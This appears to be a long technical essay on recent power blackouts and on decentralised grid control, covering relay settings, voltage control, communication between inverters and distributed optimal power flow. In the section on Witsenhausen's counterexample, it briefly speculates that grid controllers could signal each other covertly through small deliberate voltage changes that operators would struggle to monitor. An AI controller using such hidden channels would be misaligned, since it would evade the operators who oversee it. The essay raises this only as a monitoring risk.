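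At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and disconnected 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation, which had been absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was then 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt limit that most of Europe uses. The relay measured the voltage on the plant's side of the connection, where the local equipment had its own voltage control and could be closer to its limit. Agora Energiewende, a German energy policy group, points out that plants disconnected while the voltage at their connection points was still in the range they were required to ride through.

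Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts of generation disconnected near Badajoz. In the next two seconds, another 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces. Each loss removed reactive absorption, which raised the voltage at the remaining plants and set off more relays. In 78 seconds Spain lost more than 2,500 megawatts. Iberia began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco had opened by 12:33:21.

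The panel confirmed that automatic load shedding then worked as required in both countries, but it could not stop the collapse. Load shedding responds to falling frequency, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more inertia, the stored energy of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the continent.

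Many of the plants should have stayed connected for longer. The panel found relays set below the thresholds in the rules, and some that tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The rules also left little margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, but some generators could disconnect above that same voltage.

### What the Spanish control room lacked

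Neither the transmission operator nor the distribution companies could monitor or control most solar installations below 1 megawatt. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying. Standard contingency analysis did not cover the danger either, because, as Albustami and Taha point out, it ignores the overvoltage relays inside power plants.

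The operator, Red Eléctrica, also had little control over the plants it needed help from. *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026), a working paper based on the official investigations, reports that the operator sent power factor instructions to renewable plants by email and gave them several days to comply. About 24,000 megawatts of renewable capacity could have helped to control voltage, but the rules had not allowed it to. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, noted that Spain had for many years required plants to have this capability without using it, and that the operator planned to start using it only in late 2025.

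Conventional generators, which did have a duty to control voltage, performed poorly. Several large ones met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and the rules set no required response speed and no effective penalty. Red Eléctrica (2025) emphasized this failure and maintained that its reactors worked correctly but could not make up for the dynamic control that certain generators were required to provide. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the panel's findings on the generators support it. The panel also faulted the company's slow manual switching of the reactors.

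Portugal's operator, by comparison, sends voltage or reactive power targets in real time to renewable plants above 1 megawatt. No generators tripped there until 12:33:18, and its grid collapsed only because Spain lost generation. Morão takes this as confirmation that Portugal's arrangement prevents voltage-driven failures. The evidence is suggestive, but Portugal also kept its grid below 420 kilovolts, and the high voltages began in southern Spain. The comparison cannot separate the effect of real-time control from that of a wider safety margin.

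A wider view would have changed very little in the last minute. The panel judged that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only the automatic voltage control of generators, power electronics and direct-current links could have limited the voltage rise. All of these can respond to the voltage at their own location without a network map. The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive capacity in reserve could have prevented the cascade. Spain could have provided some of that reserve through better local control, without improving what its control room could see.

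A wider view might have helped in the half hour before the blackout and in the preceding weeks. Operators who knew the plant-side voltages and the real relay settings would have had reason to keep more reactors connected or start another generator. Morão lists earlier warnings in Spain, with episodes of unstable voltage on January 31, March 19, April 22 and April 24. For this reason, the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* describes the conditions as challenging but not ones that should have been "unexpected or unmanageable".

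Albustami and Taha designed a tool that would use this kind of information. For each possible event, it computes the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short period before the relay would trip, then looks for a fast change in reactive power that would prevent the trip. They tested it on four standard models and on a 2,000-bus system that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that caused a second trip within that period, and never classified a plant as safe that then tripped. These are simulations of artificial grids, but they indicate that the danger was computable. The calculation requires relay settings and details of plant equipment that a normal network model leaves out. The tool can put bounds on missing data, but it can classify fewer plants as safe when more data is missing.

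### Recommendations on visibility and on control

The panel's recommendations divide fairly evenly between visibility and control, though the fixes for the voltage rise itself are mostly about control.

To improve visibility, the panel recommended giving operators real-time data on their reactive power reserves and indicators that warn of rapid voltage changes. It called for more PMUs and other fast monitors to detect and locate oscillations. It also wanted operators to be able to monitor power flows and small generators down to individual distribution circuits, and companies to agree in advance on how to share data after an incident. The panel asked manufacturers and operators to study the small solar units that nobody could observe.

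On control, the panel asked generators to regulate voltage dynamically wherever possible instead of following a fixed power factor, and it recommended that shunt reactors switch automatically. It said Spain should keep its grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, as the rest of Europe does. It also called for smoother changes in generator output, relay settings that match the rules, and new rooftop inverters that stay connected through short periods of high voltage. It recommended that defence plans respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency.

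Most of the control measures would improve how local devices behave and need no extra information while the grid is running. Some need a wide-area study when engineers design them. A relay that stays connected at 435 kilovolts helps only if operators keep the rest of the grid far enough below that voltage, and someone has to check this for the whole system. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and monitoring them is outside its mandate.

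### North Macedonia, the Czech Republic and Chile

Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, at 04:59 on May 18, 2025, North Macedonia had a smaller blackout, also caused by high voltage. The panel concluded that the operator was running the 400-kilovolt grid above its 420-kilovolt limit, and that every transformer linking that grid to the 110-kilovolt network tripped (ENTSO-E, 2026). All the country's customers are on the 110-kilovolt side. ENTSO-E's *18 May blackout in North Macedonia* (2025) estimates that 79% of demand was lost. The operator fully restored supply in under three hours.

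ENTSO-E's *Incident in the power system of North Macedonia on May 18th* (2025), issued 12 days after the event, already mentioned unusually high voltages beforehand, along with very low consumption and very small cross-border flows. In these conditions, lines produce more reactive power than they use. The country needed more equipment to absorb the surplus, or an earlier decision to use what it had, more than it needed additional readings. A regional view might still have helped with planning, because Bulgaria's control area spent eight hours on alert that day for high voltages in its western part.

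The transformers' protection kept excessive voltage away from equipment, as intended. But all the transformers responded to the same condition and disconnected together, so the country lost its supply. A local device without data from its neighbours cannot detect whether it is the last one still connected.

A Czech incident on July 4, 2025 looks more like what happened in 2003. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line, and a couple of minutes later generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly, increasing overloads elsewhere. Operators had only minutes to prepare for the second problem.

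Chile's blackout began at 15:16 on February 25, 2025. The grid coordinator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), attributes it to the forced disconnection of both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line between Nueva Maitencillo and Nueva Pan de Azúcar. The system lost all 11,066 megawatts of its demand. Juan Carlos Olmedo, the president of the coordinator's board, blamed an unwanted operation of the line's control and protection systems, as Hoy Día reported. The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, but this failure disconnected two circuits at once. Better control-room awareness could hardly have prevented a sudden error in the line's equipment, though operators can reduce the consequences by limiting the power they send along one route.

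The blackout then impaired the operators' view of the grid by cutting power to the Cerro Navia substation in Santiago, home to the main control centre of Transelec, the country's largest transmission company, and to the SCADA system that gathers all its real-time signals. The consultancy Quanta Technology concluded in an audit, reported in La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*, that the required tests would have revealed possible weaknesses in the building's power supply. Faults in the remote control of generation and in the computer system that coordinates the lines slowed restoration, according to Primicias' *Estas fueron las causas del apagón masivo en Chile*. Chile's electricity regulator later fined two other companies the equivalent of more than 4 billion pesos each for failing to maintain backup equipment for SCADA, TVR reported.

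Transelec's trouble is relevant to any AI system that works from a central picture of the grid. Restarting a dead grid is one of the tasks where a full picture is most valuable, because operators must match each block of customers to the generation available, but it is also when data is least reliable. The Iberian panel similarly found that voice communications failed at distribution companies and generators, and that poor visibility of small generators made restoration harder. It recommended at least 24 hours of backup power for communications and measurements.

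### The cases compared

| Event | What operators could not see | What local devices did | Would a wider view have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Southwest, 2011 | Neighbouring networks, both in next-day studies and in real time | Shed load, then cut San Diego off from the north | Probably, if used before the first line tripped |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Plant-side voltages, small solar units, the shortfall in reactive power | Disconnected generators on overvoltage, some too early | Possibly in the half hour before; hardly at all in the last minute |
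| North Macedonia, 2025 | Little that explains the event; the high voltages were measurable | Disconnected all transformers to the 110-kilovolt network | Unclear; the grid was already above its limit |
| Chile, 2025 | Much of the grid during restoration, after data links failed | Opened both circuits of a major line without need | Unlikely to have stopped the start; a more robust view would have sped recovery |

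Local protection played a part in all four blackouts, and in each it had full authority to disconnect equipment that the wider system needed. The main remedy in 2011 was a better view of the wider system. In Iberia that view was also needed, but mainly to decide how local devices should respond, since the main remedy there was to improve their response.

### Measuring and damping oscillations across a continent

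The case for wide-area measurement is strongest for inter-area oscillations, because measurements at a single generator can't show which distant group it is swinging against. On August 10, 1996, a north-south oscillation on the lines between Oregon and California grew from about 25 megawatts to 1,600 in some 70 seconds and broke up the grid in the western United States. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reproduce an estimate from recorded PMU data in which damping fell from about 8% to 2% as two 500-kilovolt lines in Oregon tripped. One had sagged into a tree, and a relay then disconnected the other by mistake.

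Several western operators now have standing procedures to switch in lines or series capacitors when an oscillation appears. California's grid operator, which is the reliability coordinator for much of the West, also regularly simulates disturbances on a full model of the western grid to look for weakly damped oscillations. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues used two of its saved models, each with 29,680 buses, from 5 pm and 10 pm on April 2, 2026. Opening two 500-kilovolt lines inside California cut the damping of the main north-south oscillation from 8.6% to 7.2% in the afternoon case and from 7.6% to 6.4% in the evening case, when imports from the Northwest were much heavier.

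How much a line affects damping depends on which line it is and how much power is flowing. In a model of the 1996 grid, taking out either of two lines between Oregon and California cut damping from 4.8% to about 2%. Taking out a third line on the same route brought it to −4.1%, meaning the oscillation would grow. In a small test system, doubling the connecting lines from two to four raised damping from 2.4% to 6.2% when the power flow was heavy, but only from 4.9% to 5.3% when it was light. An operator without the network model would know that switching in a line tends to help, but not which line to choose or whether it would help enough to justify the rise in voltage that Spain experienced.

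Automatic controllers can also use PMU readings directly. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's transmission, worked with Sandia National Laboratories and Montana Tech on a damping controller for the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles. The controller compares the frequency at two distant points and adjusts the power on the line, within fixed limits, to oppose the swing between them. Tests on the live western grid showed that it added significant damping without making other oscillations worse. It has no map of the network and can change only the power on that line, but its designers needed a map to choose where to measure and to check that the controller would not disturb the rest of the grid.

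Local controllers can cause oscillations as well as be affected by them. On April 6, 2026, in the eastern United States, workers took a 500-kilovolt line out of service near several solar plants, and voltage began to oscillate over a wide area. The oscillation died away when the line returned to service. Initial analysis points to the plants' own controllers, which may have become unstable as the surrounding grid weakened. This could happen without any change in the plants, so testing each controller alone under normal conditions would not have found the fault.

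Digital Substation reports that PMU coverage was too thin for the panel investigating the Iberian blackout to reconstruct the oscillations fully. This weakens some of the panel's findings about the half hour before the collapse, but it has less effect on those about the final minute because the order of the disconnections is well established.

### Averted blackouts and hindsight

Blackouts are reported but prevented ones usually are not, so the evidence above shows much more about how wide-area awareness fails than about how often it succeeds. On the morning of April 28, five smaller oscillations in Spain died out without any action by operators, and they are in the record only because a blackout followed at 12:33. The harmless trip of the Hassayampa-North Gila line in July 2011 is also known only because of a later blackout. Without a count of such events, nobody can estimate how many blackouts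 a network map prevents each year, or how many grids ran safely for long periods without a good map. The Iberian panel recommended routine checks after every unexpected generator trip, a partial remedy that would catch faulty settings on ordinary days.

Hindsight also distorts the record by making lack of awareness look like a cause. An investigator who knows how a blackout ended can nearly always find a reading that would have warned of it, but operators on the day had thousands of readings and no reason to prefer that one. Spain's grid voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts at 12:32, and a display limited to transmission voltages would have looked better then than it had an hour earlier. A reconstruction made afterwards cannot show whether an AI system would have picked out the danger from the information available at the time.

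Simulation is a better guide because it lets investigators change one factor and hold the rest fixed. The Iberian panel did this for reactive reserves and for inertia, and got clear answers. Nobody has published a similar test for information. Such a test would give operators or software a fuller view of the same half hour, without telling them how it ended, and record what they did.

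## What a controller with a partial view cannot do

Nobody can rerun a blackout with better-informed operators, but control theorists can make the equivalent comparison mathematically. They fix the physical system and the goal, change only the data each controller receives, and calculate how much performance the best possible control rule loses. This allocation of data, called an information structure, specifies which measurements and messages each controller's action may depend on at each moment.

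Controller i chooses its action at time t by a rule u_i(t) = γ_i(I_i(t)), where I_i(t) is the data it has by then. In a centralised structure, I_i(t) contains every measurement taken anywhere up to time t, while in a purely local one it contains only the controller's own latest reading. Intermediate structures may add the controller's own past readings or delayed messages from neighbours.

Engineers use the network map when they choose the rules γ_i. Nearly all the results below assume that this map is perfect, so they show how much performance a well-designed controller loses when it has only partial live data. A controller whose designers also lacked the map could do no better.

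### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with two controllers, two steps and no network at all. A quantity starts at a random value x₀, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The first controller reads x₀ exactly and can shift it by u₁, at a cost, so that x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller receives only a noisy reading, y = x₁ + v, where the noise v has standard deviation 1. It then chooses u₂, free of charge, to cancel x₁ as closely as it can. Together they try to minimise the average of

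k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

where k sets the price of the first controller's effort.

If the second controller also received x₀, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract x₀, and the cost would be zero. Proportional rules, in which each action is a fixed multiple of the reading, are optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, provided each controller has all the data that earlier ones had. Witsenhausen proved in 1968 that they can be far from optimal when this condition fails, as it does here.

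When k = 0.1 and σ = 10, the best pair of proportional rules has an average cost of 0.99. If the first controller instead moves x₀ to +10 when it is positive and to −10 when it is negative, it in effect sends the second controller a message through the quantity itself. The second controller can tell from its noisy reading, almost without error, which of the two values it faces, and cancel it. The average cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first controller's effort.

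A single explicit message between the controllers would make Witsenhausen's problem easy, but without one the exact optimum was still unknown decades later. Controllers that cannot send messages may still be able to communicate through the physical system. On a grid, one device might make small, deliberate voltage changes that another has learned to respond to. Witsenhausen's two-step toy problem does not show that real controllers would do this, but if they did, operators would find the signals harder to monitor than ordinary messages.

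### Instabilities that local feedback cannot remove

S. H. Wang and Edward Davison asked in 1973 which systems a set of separate local controllers can stabilise at all. They considered a linear system

dx/dt = Ax + Σ_i B_i u_i, y_i = C_i x

in which controller i reads only y_i and applies only u_i. The system has modes, which are patterns of movement that grow or decay at their own rates, and these rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix A. If each controller responds in proportion to its reading, u_i = K_i y_i, the rates become the eigenvalues of A + Σ_i B_i K_i C_i. Some eigenvalues may stay the same whatever values the K_i take. These are the decentralised fixed modes. Wang and Davison proved that local linear controllers with constant settings, even ones with internal memory, can stabilise the system if and only if every fixed mode decays by itself.

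The simplest example has one quantity, x, which follows dx/dt = 0.1x + u₁, where u₁ is controller 1's action. Controller 1 can change x, but its sensors don't respond to x. Controller 2 reads x exactly, but its actions affect neither x nor anything that controller 1 reads. Any disturbance grows by about 10% a second, however engineers tune the two controllers. If controller 2 sends its reading to controller 1, the rule u₁ = −0.5x makes the disturbance die away. Without that reading, even a perfect map of the system would not help controller 1, because the map does not contain the current value of x.

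Exact fixed modes are probably rare on a real grid, where almost every reading responds slightly to almost everything. The more common problem is a mode that a local controller can hardly detect or hardly influence. Many individual generators have this problem with inter-area oscillations like the one in 1996.

### Two inverters on one feeder

A distribution feeder carries power from a substation to customers. In this example, which is small enough to work by hand, the feeder runs from the substation to a near bus and then to a far bus. Each bus has an inverter, which connects solar panels to the grid and can inject or absorb up to 0.2 units of reactive power. The voltage is 1.00 at the substation and must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 everywhere. Both segments have a reactance of 0.05. The first has a resistance of 0.01 and the second 0.07.

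Let p be the real power injected at the far bus, and let q₁ and q₂ be the reactive power injected by the near and far inverters. The usual linear approximation gives the two voltages as

V₁ = 1.00 + 0.01p + 0.05(q₁ + q₂)

V₂ = V₁ + 0.07p + 0.05q₂

The far bus sends out 1 unit of solar power on a sunny day and draws 1 unit of power in the evening. In both cases the far inverter reaches its limit for correcting its own voltage.

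| | Solar of 1 at the far bus | Load of 1 at the far bus |
|---|---|---|
| Far inverter | Absorbs 0.2 | Injects 0.2 |
| Voltages if the near inverter does nothing | Near 1.00, far 1.06 | Near 1.00, far 0.94 |
| What the near inverter must do | Absorb 0.2 | Inject 0.2 |
| Voltages afterwards | Near 0.99, far 1.05 | Near 1.01, far 0.95 |

The near inverter reads 1.00 in both cases, so any rule based on that reading alone produces the same action in both and is wrong in at least one. Test adjustments by the near inverter would not distinguish the cases either, because the near voltage is 1.00 + 0.05q₁ in both as long as the far inverter stays at its limit. If the near inverter moves the full amount in the wrong direction, the far voltage goes to 1.07 or 0.93.

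The correct action is also the reverse of what an ordinary local rule would do. The near inverter has to keep absorbing reactive power when its own voltage is slightly low, and keep injecting it when its own voltage is slightly high.

One message from the far inverter is enough to tell which way the near inverter should act. If the far inverter reports that it is at its upper limit, meaning that it is injecting all the reactive power it can, the near inverter should inject too. If it reports its lower limit, the near inverter should absorb. Neither device needs a map of the network, because on any feeder that branches like a tree, injecting reactive power at one bus never lowers the voltage at another. The same approach fails for overloaded transmission lines, because raising a generator's output may relieve a given line or load it further, depending on where the two are in the network.

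A controller with memory has more information. Suppose the solar power arrives suddenly and the far inverter responds a second later. The near voltage jumps to 1.01 and returns to 1.00, whereas a sudden load would make it dip to 0.99 first. A near inverter that kept this record could tell the two cases apart, provided nothing else on the feeder changed in the same second. But suppose the far inverter always exchanges 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of real power, much as Spain's fixed-power-factor plants did in 2025. Memory then doesn't help, because the near voltage stays at exactly 1.00 whether the solar output or the load is rising.

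The example assumes that the near inverter measures only its own voltage. A meter on the line between the two buses would show power flowing towards the substation in one case and away from it in the other. An added sensor can therefore take the place of a message.

### When purely local voltage control succeeds

Bolognani, Carli, Cavraro and Zampieri proved in *On the Need for Communication for Voltage Regulation of Power Distribution Grids* that, on some feeders, purely local rules fail to reach reactive power settings that would satisfy every limit. Magnússon, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Voltage Control Using Limited Communication*, interpret this result broadly, to mean that the voltage control problem generally has no solution without communication, even for controllers that use the full history of their own voltages and injections.

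Many feeders are easier than that. Zhang, Domíguez-García and Tse (2013), in *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks*, studied a rule that needs no messages:

Q_i[t+1] = Q_i[t] − d_i (V_i[t]² − V_ref²)

Each bus lowers its reactive injection Q_i when its voltage is above the reference V_ref and raises it when the voltage is below. The step size d_i sets how strongly it reacts. Such rules were worth studying because California already had 2,900 megawatts of distributed solar and similar generation, while most of its distribution networks had no real-time two-way communication link to it.

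Let M be the matrix whose entry M_ik gives the change in the squared voltage at bus i when bus k injects slightly more reactive power. The rule brings every voltage to its reference if there are positive step sizes that make DM + MᵀD positive definite, where D is the diagonal matrix of step sizes. Roughly, this means that the combined adjustments always shrink the voltage errors. If the lines meet a condition that should hold in nearly all practical cases, planners need to check only the highest demand, because a feeder that meets this test there also meets it at every lower demand.

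Long feeders and heavy loads make the condition fail. On a chain of identical lines, the range of power injections for which the rule is stable shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer. The rule met the condition on standard test feeders with 8 and 34 buses, but not on one with 123. The 34-bus feeder became unstable when demand rose to three times its normal level, and its voltages swung widely at 3.5 times normal demand.

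The analysis also assumes that inverters can supply any amount of reactive power. To hold both buses of the two-inverter feeder at exactly 1.00 on the sunny day, the far inverter would have to absorb 1.4 units and the near one inject 1.2, which are seven and six times their limits of 0.2. The example requires messages because of these limits. If the far inverter could absorb 0.3, it could bring its own voltage down to 1.05 without help.

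### Two bits at a time

A controller that needs messages may need only very short ones. In Magnússon and colleagues' algorithm, each bus sends its neighbours two bits per step. One bit indicates whether the bus's calculated injection is above the device's upper limit, and the other whether it is below the lower limit. This is the same message as in the two-inverter example, but repeated at every step.

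Each bus keeps two sets of running totals. One grows while its voltage is outside the permitted band, and the other while its calculated injection is outside the device's limits. The second set depends only on the two bits, so neighbours can keep exact copies of each other's limit totals. Each bus then calculates its next injection from its own voltage totals and the limit totals around it, weighted by the reactances of the lines to its neighbours. The totals work like prices, and in a related method for distributed optimal power flow, regions exchange prices at their boundaries.

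The proof guarantees that the settings come within any chosen error ε of satisfying all the limits after at most

T = 16 N³ L Q λ_max / ε²

steps, rounded up. Here N is the number of buses, Q is the square of the largest reactive limit, λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that links reactive injections to squared voltages, and L depends on all that matrix's eigenvalues. For the two-inverter feeder and an error of 0.01, the formula allows about 700,000 steps, which would take most of a day at ten steps a second. This is a worst-case figure. In simulations with the full nonlinear equations, the two-bit version performed about as well as one that exchanges exact numbers.

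The guarantee has other gaps. It shows that the settings come close at some step, not that they stay close. A separate theorem covers staying close, but only if the feeder has some slack. The two-inverter feeder has none because only one combination of settings satisfies its limits. The algorithm also allows the calculated injection to exceed a device's limit on the way to the solution, even though a real inverter cannot.

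Of the network map, a bus running this algorithm stores only the reactances of its own lines. But choosing step sizes for which the proof holds requires computing L once from the whole network. The algorithm sends few enough bits that they can travel over the power lines themselves, so this preparation may take more effort than the communication.

### What extra links are worth

The theorems show when communication is necessary, but not how much it helps on an ordinary day. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this by simulating the campus grid at the University of California, San Diego, using a model with 49 buses and 13 solar inverters. They trained neural networks to imitate the optimal settings, using 22 days of data from February 2020, and tested them on data from February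 29. The four versions differed only in how many inverters shared their voltage readings. The objective combines voltage errors with power losses.

| Controllers | Who shares voltage readings | Cost over the day | Reduction from no control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 2.376 | – |
| Local | Nobody | 0.772 | 67.5% |
| Small groups | Five groups of one to four inverters | 0.758 | 68.1% |
| Large groups | Two overlapping groups, of 12 and 5 | 0.721 | 69.6% |
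| Fully connected | All 13 inverters | 0.699 | 70.6% |
| Optimal power flow | The whole network | 0.456 | 80.8% |

Local controllers achieved most of the possible improvement. Connecting all 13 inverters lowered the remaining cost by another 9.5%, which closed less than a quarter of the gap to the optimum. The fully connected controllers still lacked readings from the 35 buses that had no controllable inverter, and a stability constraint kept them from matching the optimal settings exactly. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two limits on the remaining gap.

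The training data contained the two-inverter problem in a realistic setting. The same voltage at a single bus corresponded to many different optimal actions, depending on conditions elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues call this data inconsistency. The local controllers could learn only the general trend, while the fully connected controllers followed the optimum closely.

Messages also relaxed the stability constraint. The proof for local controllers requires each inverter to inject less as its own voltage rises. With messages, only the group as a whole has to meet the equivalent condition, so one inverter may inject more as its own voltage rises if others compensate. The near inverter in the example has to do this. Yuan and colleagues expect communication links to be most useful between buses far from the substation, which run out of capacity, and buses with spare capacity.

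An earlier study, *Dynamic Power Distribution System Management With a Locally Connected Communication Network* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2018), found a much larger benefit. It divided the 12 controllable buses of a standard test feeder into areas. Controllers shared everything within their area and nothing with other areas, and each area minimised its own cost given what the others did. The total cost was 14% above the optimum with three areas, 25% above with five, and 58% above with every bus on its own.

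The two results are not directly comparable, because the feeders, cost functions and controllable equipment differ. The controllers' objectives may also explain part of the difference. Each isolated bus in the 2018 study regulated its own voltage, while the local controllers in the 2025 study had learned from centrally computed solutions to act in ways that usually suit the whole network. If the objectives do matter, this kind of training can replace some communication.

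The way engineers divide a system among controllers matters, as well as the number of pieces. Blizard and Stockar (2025), in *Optimality Loss Minimization in Distributed Control with Application to District Heating*, simulated 12 hours of a network that pipes hot water from a plant to four buildings. Under distributed control, each controller ran one group of pipes and exchanged predicted temperatures, flows and pressures with its neighbours until the predictions agreed. The network lost 1.85 gigajoules of heat under centralised control, 1.88 (about 2% more) with a carefully chosen division, and 2.26 (about 22% more) with a standard division of similar size.

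The better division grouped some pipes that were not connected to each other, which a rule such as "share data with your physical neighbours" would not have produced. Finding it took a search through 81,186 divisions, only 6.2% of which reached agreement within 20 rounds of messages. The program compared the ones that worked with the centralised solution. The method is hard to scale, since even this network of 15 elements has about 1.4 billion possible divisions.

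Wu, van Schuppen and Lin (2026), in *Control and Stability of a Multilevel Power System for a Future Distribution Network*, made the comparison mathematically for a region of 3 million people. The region, its 10 cities and its 100 towns each have one controller, which uses stored energy to steady frequency and voltage on the basis of its own state alone. Forecasts of demand pass up from town to city to region every five minutes. The analysis guarantees stability if the links between levels disturb each controller less than its own feedback can correct. It also limits the extra cost of local control:

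0 ≤ J_d − J_c ≤ (M/α) · ‖(F_d − F_c)ᵀ R (F_d − F_c)‖ · ‖x(0)‖²

J_d and J_c are the costs under distributed and centralised control, F_d and F_c are the corresponding feedback gains, R is the weight on control effort, and x(0) is the initial disturbance. M and α depend on how the system settles under distributed control.

The extra cost is therefore small when the local settings resemble the centralised ones. The upper bound on this cost grows with the square of the disturbance, so it is loosest in an emergency. The model is also least accurate then, because it is linear and describes only small departures from normal operation. It assumes that buildings never send power back to the grid, so it leaves out much of what rooftop solar does.

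### Wrong maps, late messages and faulty controllers

Like relay settings, all these designs depend on a study of the whole network, and their guarantees hold only while the model used in that study is accurate. Magnússon and colleagues treat the network matrix as generally fixed, but Yuan and colleagues point out that utilities frequently reconfigure distribution grids. If a utility moved the near bus in the example to a different feeder without updating the controllers, the near inverter would keep responding to the far inverter's messages. Its response would shift voltages on the new feeder and would not help the far bus.

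A link that fails can be worse than having no link. If the link fails on the sunny day and the near inverter keeps acting on the last message, it will still be absorbing reactive power in the evening. The far voltage will then be 0.93, compared with 0.94 if the near inverter were switched off. A rule that returns the inverter to zero after a period of silence avoids this, but gives up the benefit of the link whenever it fails. The theorems on few bits and fixed modes do not cover what the inverter should do when messages stop, since they assume that a link either works or does not exist.

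Theoretical guarantees are stronger for moderate delay and noise. Zhang, Shi and colleagues proved that their areas still settle when they update at irregular times, and that changing conditions and measurement errors cause only a bounded error. Each area measures actual voltages at every step, so it detects the effects of the other areas through the grid without receiving messages. In the San Diego simulations, measurement noise of 1% raised the cost of the local controllers by about 0.4% and that of the fully connected ones by 0.1%. Neither result covers a link that goes down for hours.

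Controllers can also create hazards. The voltage swings on the heavily loaded 34-bus feeder came from inverters that were each following a sensible rule. Yuan and colleagues report from earlier work that learned controllers without a stability constraint can easily destabilise a feeder, especially when voltages are already far from normal. Stability proofs address this danger, but mostly for the linear approximation and a network that matches the model.

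None of these results addresses a controller that pursues the wrong goal. Each one compares controllers that do their assigned job with different amounts of data, so it can measure the performance lost by withholding data but not the harm that withholding might prevent. The loss is close to zero on a short, lightly loaded feeder with reactive power to spare. On a feeder near its limits, withholding data can leave the controller without a solution it would otherwise have found, though a two-bit message may be enough to prevent this.

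## Optimising a grid without a shared map: distributed optimal power flow

Inverters on a feeder can manage with two-bit messages because they only have to keep voltages within limits. Control areas have the harder job of finding the cheapest generator settings that respect every network limit, including the capacity of each line. This calculation is called optimal power flow (OPF). Operators have traditionally run it centrally, on one model of the whole system. In distributed OPF, each region keeps its own model and exchanges a few numbers with its neighbours.

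### The calculation

Alkhraijah, Menendez and Molzahn (2021), in *Assessing the Impacts of Nonideal Communications on Distributed Optimal Power Flow Algorithms*, use a simplified version known as DC OPF. It assumes that all voltages are at their nominal level and that angle differences are small, which turns the sine formula for power transfer into a straight line. Let p_i be the power generated at bus i, d_i the demand there and θ_i the voltage angle. Let B_ij be the susceptance of the line from i to j, roughly one divided by its reactance. The computer looks for the outputs and angles that minimise the total cost of generation,

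Σ_i f_i(p_i)

subject to these limits:

p_i − d_i = Σ_j B_ij(θ_i − θ_j) at every bus

P_i^min ≤ p_i ≤ P_i^max for every generator

−P_ij^max ≤ B_ij(θ_i − θ_j) ≤ P_ij^max for every line

One bus has its angle fixed at zero as a reference. Power must balance at every bus, so any power a bus generates beyond its own demand must leave on its lines. This condition also links the whole network, because a change at one generator shifts angles, and therefore flows, far away.

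DC OPF leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could not have represented the voltage rise that blacked out Spain in 2025. The full version, AC OPF, includes both, but it is non-convex, so a solution can be better than every nearby one without being the best overall. Distributed algorithms may therefore reach different solutions depending on where they start. Neither version, as stated here, covers the N-1 rule, because the limits apply only when all lines are in service.

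### Two regions that exchange only prices

Suppose region A can generate g megawatts at a cost of 0.05g² dollars an hour and has a demand of 100 megawatts. Region B's cost is 0.10g², and its demand is 200. If each region supplies itself, A pays $500 an hour and B pays $4,000, or $4,500 in total. With a line between them, the cheapest plan is for A to generate 200 megawatts and send 100 of them to B, which generates the other 100 it needs. The total cost falls to $3,000 an hour.

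The operators can find this plan without showing each other their costs or networks. Each announces its marginal price, the cost of producing one more megawatt, which is 0.1g in A and 0.2g in B. They then change the transfer by twice the gap between the two prices and repeat.

| Round | Transfer (MW) | Price in A ($/MWh) | Price in B ($/MWh) | Total cost ($/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10.00 | 40.00 | 4,500 |
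| 1 | 60 | 16.00 | 28.00 | 3,240 |
| 2 | 84 | 18.40 | 23.20 | 3,038 |
| 3 | 93.6 | 19.36 | 21.28 | 3,006 |
| Optimum | 100 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 3,000 |

Each round removes 60% of the remaining error. If the line can carry only 60 megawatts, the transfer stops there and the cost stays at $3,240. The prices stay $12 apart, which is how much one more megawatt of line capacity would save per hour.

The operators still need some information about both regions to choose the multiplier. With these costs, any multiplier above about 6.7 makes the rule unstable. A multiplier of 7 would give transfers of 210, −21 and 233 megawatts, each further from the answer than the last.

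The prices also reveal information about each region's costs and demand. A's operator sees B's price drop from $40 to $28 as the transfer rises from 0 to 60 megawatts, or 20 cents per megawatt. If the operator guesses that B's cost has the same form as A's, it can use these two prices to calculate B's cost coefficient, 0.10, and its demand, 200 megawatts. A real region has many generators and congested lines, so a few prices would reveal much less.

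### Copies, penalties and prices

Most research on distributed OPF uses more elaborate methods, and one of the best known is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). In ADMM, the two regions joined by a line each keep their own copy of the boundary variables, which are the voltage angles at the line's ends. The problem then splits into regional problems linked only by the requirement that the copies agree.

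In the second step, each region m solves its own OPF, with all its own lines and generators, and adds a charge for disagreement:

Σ_i f_i(p_i) + Σ_i [ λ_i(θ_i^c − θ_i^m) + (α/2)(θ_i^c − θ_i^m)² ]

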